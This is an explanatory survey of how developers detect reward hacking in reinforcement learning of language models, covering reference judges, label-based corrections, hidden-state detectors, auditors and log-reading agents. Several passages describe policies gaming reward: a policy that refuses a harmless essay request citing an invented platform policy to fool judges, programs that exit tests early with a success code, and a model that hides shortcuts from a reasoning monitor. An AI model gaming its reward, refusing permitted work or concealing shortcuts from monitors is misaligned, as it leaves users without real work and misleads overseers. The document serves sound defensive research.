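The highest score on a noisy curve is partly due to luck. If quality stays level over ten checkpoints and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the scores after it will look like a decline. A developer can guard against this by waiting for several low scores in a row and by testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts.

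### Choosing the reference evaluator

Tasks with checkable answers provide the most independent reference. Zhou had Qwen3 models answer grade-school math problems, judge their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on the resulting preferences. A hidden check compared the final answers with an answer key. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

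The check works only where an answer key exists, and success on mathematics may not reflect how the policy handles open-ended requests. Tests can also have gaps. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which incomplete tests of Python programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on other problems rose by only 0.2.

For open-ended tasks, most developers use a judge from another model family, hoping that it makes different errors. Zhou tested this by giving the same answers to judges that were not used in training.

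| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | TPR − FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

These rates imply that with Llama as the reference judge, the pass rate would have risen from about 54 to 58 percent, and with Gemma, from about 81 to 93 percent. Even the strict panel's pass rate would have risen, from about 50 to 57 percent, although there was no real improvement. The gap between Llama and the training judge would have widened noticeably, but a developer waiting for the reference pass rate to fall would have kept training.

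Zhou produced this result under unfavorable conditions. He suppressed the policy's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers that training could make convincing. With reasoning on, the training judge's pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. The judges were also small by current standards.

Judges in larger panels also share blind spots. In Jain and colleagues' Python feedback data, all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

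Changing how a judge works may help more than changing which model does the judging. When Zhou asked a judge to solve each problem again while checking a proposed answer, it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 percent. The second method suits questions with one short answer that the judge can find for itself, but not essays, which have no such answer.

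Human experts can judge essays if they have enough time, but the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have made a poor reference. Because careful reading takes time, a developer may want to begin with the outputs most likely to reveal a problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately examines prompts where the proxy reward scores the trained policy's answer higher than the original one, and records how often a reference judge labels the new answer an exploit. Such a sample helps find faults, but it cannot show how common they are among all outputs.

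If the better evaluator also helps to train the policy, even occasionally, it is no longer an independent reference. Occasional use may also fail to correct the policy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a trusted checker had to supply the reward every second step to prevent collapse, and the policy still kept producing the exploit.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

A small set of human labels can be used to correct an AI judge's pass rate. Rearranging the pass-rate identity for lenient judges gives the share q of outputs that are good:

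$$q = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and adds confidence intervals. To estimate the two rates, people take a sample of outputs that the judge has graded, label each one as good or bad, and count how many of each kind the judge passed (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

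The formula is accurate only if these rates are, and training can change them. For example, a judge's TPR might stay at 0.96 while its FPR rises from 0.75 to 0.82.

| Checkpoint | Pass rate | Current FPR | Good outputs, using the current FPR | Good outputs, using the first FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 75% | 24% | 24% |
| Late | 83% | 82% | 7% | 38% |

The pass rate rose by 3 points while the share of good outputs fell from (0.80 − 0.75)/0.21 = 24 percent to (0.83 − 0.82)/0.14 = 7 percent. A developer who kept using the first FPR would conclude that the share had risen to 38 percent. This is worse than making no correction, because the false improvement is 14 points instead of 3.

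In Zhou's results, the judge accepted about 96 percent of correct answers and 65 percent of wrong ones before training. With those rates, the formula correctly estimates accuracy at 21 percent from the judge's pass rate of 72 percent. After training, the pass rate was 94 percent, and the formula with the same rates would estimate accuracy at about 92 percent, when it was actually 20 percent.

A judge's error rates can change even when no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. They recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A developer who wants to stop training in time must also label some outputs during the run.

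The number of labels needed depends on the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction multiplies errors in the estimated rates by 1/(TPR − FPR), which is nearly 5 for the early checkpoint in the table. If the rates were estimated from 200 randomly chosen outputs, the corrected figure of 24 percent would have a standard error of about 13 points. Counting the good outputs among those 200 would give a standard error of 3 points.

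Developers do better to use the human labels alone when the judge is very lenient. The correction is worthwhile when the judge is accurate. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, it would reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points if the judge has graded many more outputs than people have.

Jain and colleagues developed a regression that combines the judgments of many models. Each of their 14 models graded the feedback written by all 14, which gave 196 pass rates. The regression estimates 42 unknowns, which are the share of each model's feedback that is valid and each model's two error rates as a judge. It is fitted to the pass rates and to human labels where these exist, with the most weight on matching the judges' ability to catch invalid feedback.

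Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one model's feedback made the regression about as accurate as the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced the maximum error to 1.2 points. But people had labeled the feedback of only six models, so each test with five left one model to predict, and 1.2 points is the average over the six possible tests. The six models were also similar enough that predicting each one's share of valid feedback as the mean of the other five would give an average error of only 2.3 points.

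One could treat training checkpoints as the different models, but Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Training against a judge can break that assumption, so the labels would have to cover outputs from late checkpoints. Nobody has tested the method in this setting.

If the reference judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it during a run. Human labels can also help detect this. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing a few fixed, human-labeled outputs into the stream that the judge scores. Because these outputs never change, a shift in their scores comes from a change in the judge rather than the policy.

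### Stress-testing the training judge

Developers can also use an evaluator stress test to check whether a rise in reward comes from the content of the outputs or their form. The test changes one and keeps the other fixed. Rewriting an answer in plain prose or deleting its self-praise changes only the form, so a sound evaluator's score should move little. Replacing a correct figure with a wrong one changes only the content, and the score should fall clearly.

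Repeating the test on successive checkpoints shows what the policy has learned. Suppose training raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.80. Another model then rewrites the answers from before and after training in the same plain style, and their average scores become 0.48 and 0.63. The gain shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15, so half of it depended on wording. Both sets need rewriting because a clumsy rewriter can lower any answer's score.

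Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared.

Stress tests need no reference evaluator, but someone still has to check that the rewriting kept the meaning. They also cover only the changes a developer thinks to make. Rephrasing would probably not have exposed Zhou's policy, because the wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted were tidy but had arithmetic errors. Inserting errors into correct solutions would have been a better test. Some changes in form are also improvements, since a clearer explanation deserves a higher score even if the facts are the same.

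### When the policy fools the reference judge too

All of these comparisons assume that the policy has not learned to fool the reference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which it had, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, to serve as training judges. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

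The researchers trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps and tested checkpoints on 1,000 new prompts. The proxy reward eventually came close to its maximum with both reasoning and non-reasoning training judges. With non-reasoning judges, the reference reward followed the familiar pattern of ending in a steep decline. Larger judges delayed this decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

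With the reasoning judges, the reference reward rose as well, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the procedure described above, these runs counted as successful. But when the researchers read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that the model had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy banning essays about habits. The same strategy appeared in all 100 outputs they inspected.

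This trick worked on the reference judge even after the judge's instructions were rewritten to describe it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the hard prompts section, the policy scored only 39 percent, but a policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86 percent.

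How the training judges learned seems to have been decisive. The successful ones had imitated the reference judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the reference's scores alone, the policies fooled only the training judge, and this was visible in the reference reward. A training judge that has copied a reference judge's reasoning probably shares its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one can exploit both. A developer should therefore avoid a reference that taught the training judge. GPT-4.1 had not taught the training judge, but both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI, so this experiment does not show that the trick would fool judges from other developers.

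The sudden acceleration after step 700 was a warning, though a real breakthrough might look similar. Reading a few dozen outputs would have shown which it was. A hidden set of problems with checkable answers probably would have too, since a refusal contains no answer to mark as correct.

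## Detecting divergence from the model's internals and training logs

A reference judge adds expense at every checkpoint, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Several newer signals don't require a better judge. They come from the activations of the reward model or the policy, the probabilities the policy assigns to its own answers, or the saved training log. Most tests of these signals used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and kinds of shortcut the researchers already knew about, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the signals would work on a frontier model that finds a new shortcut.

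### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model computes its score from a vector of internal activations. Two responses can have the same score and very different vectors, so a change in the policy's outputs may show up in the vectors but not in the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for such changes with InfoRM, one of the reward model designs that Hahm and colleagues tested as a remedy. InfoRM compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Its training loss favors numbers that help predict raters' choices and penalizes other information about the response.

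A 2024 version of this work used a cluster separation index, which measures how far groups of the trained policy's responses lie from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space. Its successor, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), is the share of the trained policy's responses that lie unusually far from the starting policy's.

To compute MOP, the starting policy and the current policy both answer a set of prompts, and InfoRM turns each response into a vector s. The program calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the starting policy's vectors. It then measures how far each of the current policy's vectors lies from them:

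$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

This squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the starting policy's vectors vary in each direction. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 then gives a squared distance of 0.25 along the first coordinate and 25 along the second. Euclidean distance is the same for both shifts, and in a test with Llama 2 7B it hardly separated bad responses from normal ones.

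If the starting policy's vectors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers. With 128 numbers, d² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1 percent of the starting policy's responses. MOP is the share of the current policy's responses beyond that limit, so it should be about 1 percent for a policy that has not changed. Real vectors are not quite normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues first discard the starting policy's outliers.

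The researchers tested the idea on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 marked a response as reward hacking if it repeated itself, refused a harmless request or strayed from the question. The marked responses were consistently outliers, while the policy's other responses stayed close to the starting policy's. When the researchers trained policies with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the starting one also fell late in these runs. MOP therefore seems to indicate that deterioration has begun, but there is no clear evidence that it rises beforehand.

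Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. The resulting policy did substantially better than one trained to the end with the same reward model, and it also beat one trained with a KL penalty. But this test covered only general and helpfulness prompts, where the KL penalty was a weak baseline. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with InfoRM beat the KL-penalized policy on 64.4 percent of helpfulness prompts and lost on 9.9 percent. On harmful requests, it won only 34.9 percent and lost 28.4 percent.

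In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to bad responses, so a developer who trains with one would also have to build an InfoRM model just for monitoring. MOP also measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is. It can flag repetition and needless refusals because they differ from the starting policy's normal answers, but it may miss a persuasive wrong answer that resembles them, and it may flag a real improvement as an outlier. GPT-4's three criteria cover only conspicuous failures, so these tests do not show whether MOP would detect sycophancy.

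### The policy's own hidden states

The policy's hidden states (the activations of its layers) also carry information about quality. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared these states for pairs of responses in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Two responses with different preference labels had less similar hidden states than two with the same label, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with less similar deep-layer states also tended to have reward model scores that were further apart.

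These correlations suggest that hidden states could help reveal divergence. But the states correlate with both human preferences and the reward model's scores, so it is unclear which they would track when the two disagree. Instead of building a detector, Huang and colleagues fed the hidden states into the reward model and updated its scoring layers at every training step. This raised the policy's win rate on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 points. The updates used no new human labels and treated the reward model's own highest-scoring response in each group as the preferred one, so a reward model that overrates long answers could strengthen its own bias.

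Ustaomeroglu and Qu (November 2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a detector that reads hidden states. They wanted it ready before the model began to cheat, so they could not use examples from a cheating model. Their policy, gpt-oss-20b, wrote Python programs for contest problems. The tests had known weaknesses, such as letting a program end the test process early with a code that signals success.

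A separate language model wrote example transcripts in which the writer used an exploit, considered one and rejected it, or solved the problem without thinking of one. The researchers ran these transcripts through the original policy and recorded the hidden states at one intermediate layer. They trained a small network to compress the states, predict the next compressed state, and mark passages in which the writer adopts or carries out an exploit.

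After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy often cheated, which it had almost never done before training. The researchers used the unchanged detector to score each token in 553 of the trained policy's responses. Its AUROC was 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen cheating token scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 99.5 percent of the time. This figure excludes passages that only considered an exploit, which are probably the hardest to classify.

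The detector flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. It caught every cheating response but also flagged 14 non-cheating ones. Ten of those 14 contained exploit-related reasoning, including one in which the policy selected an exploit but stopped before writing any code.

In a version trained without labels, the compressed states within a response began, on average, to resemble those typical of cheating before the first token that the researchers had marked as cheating. It is less clear how early the detector would warn during a training run, because this test used a policy that already cheated often. The transcripts also described the types of exploit that the policy later used, so the test does not cover unanticipated exploits.

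### The self-internalization gap

A policy that learns from a rubric should learn to write the kind of answer it would write when shown the rubric, even when it can't see it. Mahmoud and colleagues used this idea to develop a signal for their rubric-trained policies called the self-internalization gap.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions and writes ten answers to each. The program then calculates how probable each answer y is for the same policy without the rubric and with it:

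$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\log \pi(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\log \pi(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{rubric}_i)}{T_i}$$

Here N is the number of answers, 3,000 in this case, and T is the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is then −0.4, so each token is on average about 67 percent as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write that way without the rubric.

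In the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference reward. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. Matching the position of the peak is a harder test, and in all four runs the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the reference reward. The training judge's score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop, even when policies trained with the weak judge had already stopped improving.

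The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge using larger policies.

| Policy size (parameters) | Reference reward peaks at step | Gap peaks at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 325 |

A developer who chose the checkpoint at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the best reference reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest. Both losses are small, so by this measure the signal mainly saves computing time. The developer can identify the peak only after training has passed it, so they have to continue training for a while and keep the earlier checkpoints.

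The gap could close simply because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both weak-judge runs by having the reference judges grade those answers at ten checkpoints. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, so the quality of those answers was stable. Growing length does not explain the results either. Medical answers grew more under the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stopped closing under the weak judge.

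A serious limitation of the signal is that it depends on the rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model. If a rubric rewards coverage and neglects accuracy, a policy that learns to pad its answers with every item in the rubric will move closer to its own rubric-guided answers, and the gap would shrink as if the policy were improving. Each run also used only one random seed, so the peaks might agree less closely in a repeat.

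### Training an auditor against a hacker

Detectors need examples of exploits, and developers may not have any. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) produce them by training two models against each other. The hacker is a language model that learns, through PPO, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The hacker receives the reward

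$$r(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. With λ equal to 1, the hacker loses about 0.1 points when the auditor puts the probability at 90 percent and 4.6 points when the auditor puts it at 1 percent. It therefore gains most from high-scoring responses that the auditor does not suspect.

The auditor's genuine examples are responses that raters preferred, after a check against measures specific to each task. Choosing examples of exploits is harder, because some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good. The researchers rank these responses by

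$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

G is the hacker's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the hacker's, both in the reward model's internal space. It is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

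Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response 2 and the hacker's response 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the hacker's response improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.2, the extra reward comes from something else, and S is 1.6, which makes the response a good example of an exploit. A store of past exploits that the auditor found difficult keeps the auditor from forgetting them as the hacker changes its methods.

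Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and programs that pass their tests without solving the task, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits with similarly high rewards.

| Evaluator | Average score, genuine responses | Average score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
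| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activations thus contain information about exploits that its score does not reflect. The auditor's AUROC averaged 0.82 across the three tasks, which is useful but far from perfect. Its reported error rates on high-scoring responses were 4 to 9 percent. Those rates must come from an easier set of responses, because they imply an AUROC of at least 0.85.

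During ordinary PPO training, a growing share of outputs received high rewards but were classified as exploits by the auditor. The share reached 26 percent for sycophancy, 40 percent for length and 42 percent for programming. A developer could plot this share during training as a warning. How much time they would have to react would depend on the task, since reward and quality diverged late in training for sycophancy but early and abruptly for programming.

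An auditor may fail to detect exploits unlike those its hacker found. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing, when auditors trained on either of these were tested on programming exploits, or the reverse.

Biased raters are also a problem, because the method uses the responses they prefer to define what is genuine. If raters favor agreement, the direction from rejected to preferred responses points partly toward agreement, so a sycophantic response may pass as an improvement. The task-specific checks reduce this risk where a developer has a reliable measure. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

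### Reading the training log

A developer without access to activations can still search the training log. Wang and colleagues tested this on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy exploited a bias they had added to the judge. They gave an AI agent each sample's step number, prompt, rubric, output and total score, but hid the clean reward and the added bonus.

The agent starts by comparing outputs from early and late in the run. When it suspects a shortcut, it writes code to count how often the feature appears and narrows down the step where the count begins to rise. It then examines high-scoring samples, and raises no alarm if it confirms none of its suspicions. The researchers compared it with general coding agents and with simpler monitors that read one step at a time. The table shows the best version of each.

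| Run | Reference onset (step) | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Medical, friendly closing | 68 | 75 | 91 | Missed |

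The log-reading agent flagged all six runs and dated the onset with an average error of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the format bias, whose reference onset is uncertain. General coding agents also flagged every run but dated the onset less accurately. The step-by-step monitors missed all three medical runs, even with access to the scores. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears far more often than it did 100 steps earlier.

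The agent dates the onset in hindsight, because it needs later outputs to compare with earlier ones. The test does not show how many steps after the onset the agent would have raised an alarm in a live run. Every run in the table also contained an exploited bias, so the perfect detection rate does not measure false alarms. The two CHERRL runs where the policy never exploited the bias would be a natural test for them. Each run had only one added bias, but a real judge has many, and a policy may exploit them together.

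### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A developer with a working detector may also want to use it in training to reduce the reward for outputs it flags. The policy can then gain reward by giving up the shortcut or by hiding it from the detector, and the detector's score falls either way.

Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from InfoRM's reward as a penalty. MOP then stayed low, but this proves little because MOP measures the same distance. GPT-4's comparisons of the policies' responses are better evidence. On prompts about harmful requests, the Llama 2 policy trained with the penalty won 39.2 percent of comparisons with the policy trained without it and lost 16.3 percent.

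Beigi and colleagues multiplied the reward by the auditor's probability raised to a power γ of 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a response that the auditor rates 0.9 keeps 81 percent of its reward, while one rated 0.2 keeps 4 percent. The rule works only if rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a fraction would raise it.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced sycophancy on a separate test from 67.6 to 36.4 percent, close to the 34.1 percent measured before reinforcement learning. The share of programs that gamed their tests fell from 56.9 to 18.4 percent, and slightly more programs passed held-out tests. These measures did not depend on the auditor, so the policy had not simply learned to evade it. Gaming was still much more common than the 3.8 percent before training, so the auditor may miss some exploits.

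Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept their hidden-state detector fixed and tried two ways of training with it. In one, reward shaping, flagged tokens received a penalty, and heavily flagged responses lost the reward for passing the tests. Cheating stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three repeats, and the policies solved more new problems without cheating than policies trained without the detector. A simpler linear detector gave similar results, but a third detector, based on the difference between average hidden states, caused the reward to collapse.

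In the other method, the researchers added the detector's score directly to the training loss. They then ran known cheating responses through the trained models to test whether the detector could still recognize them. It caught nearly all of them after reward shaping, but after 720 steps with the direct penalty, the responses no longer triggered its original alarm rules. A low score after training with the direct penalty could therefore mean that the model had stopped cheating or that the detector could no longer recognize cheating.

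This is probably because the two methods give the optimizer different information. With a direct penalty, gradients pass through the detector and indicate exactly how to change the hidden states to lower its score, even if the text stays the same. Reward shaping only makes some sampled responses more likely and others less likely, and the most obvious way to avoid the penalty is to produce responses that don't use the exploit.

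Putting the penalty in the reward is not always safe, though. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was taking a shortcut. The model learned to keep taking shortcuts without revealing them in its reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk more than it had.

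The two cases differ in how easily the policy could satisfy the penalty without changing its behavior. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward shaping, the detector read hidden states throughout the reasoning and the answer, and an exploit it flagged strongly earned no reward for passing the tests. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and penalties all differed. A more capable policy or a longer run might still learn to evade a hidden-state detector.

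A developer who trains with a detector can repeat Ustaomeroglu and Qu's check at every checkpoint by running a fixed set of known exploits through the current model. If the detector stops flagging them, a lack of flags on new outputs is no longer evidence that the policy is behaving well. The check covers only exploits in the set, so the developer also needs a measure of quality that isn't used in training, such as hidden tests for programs.
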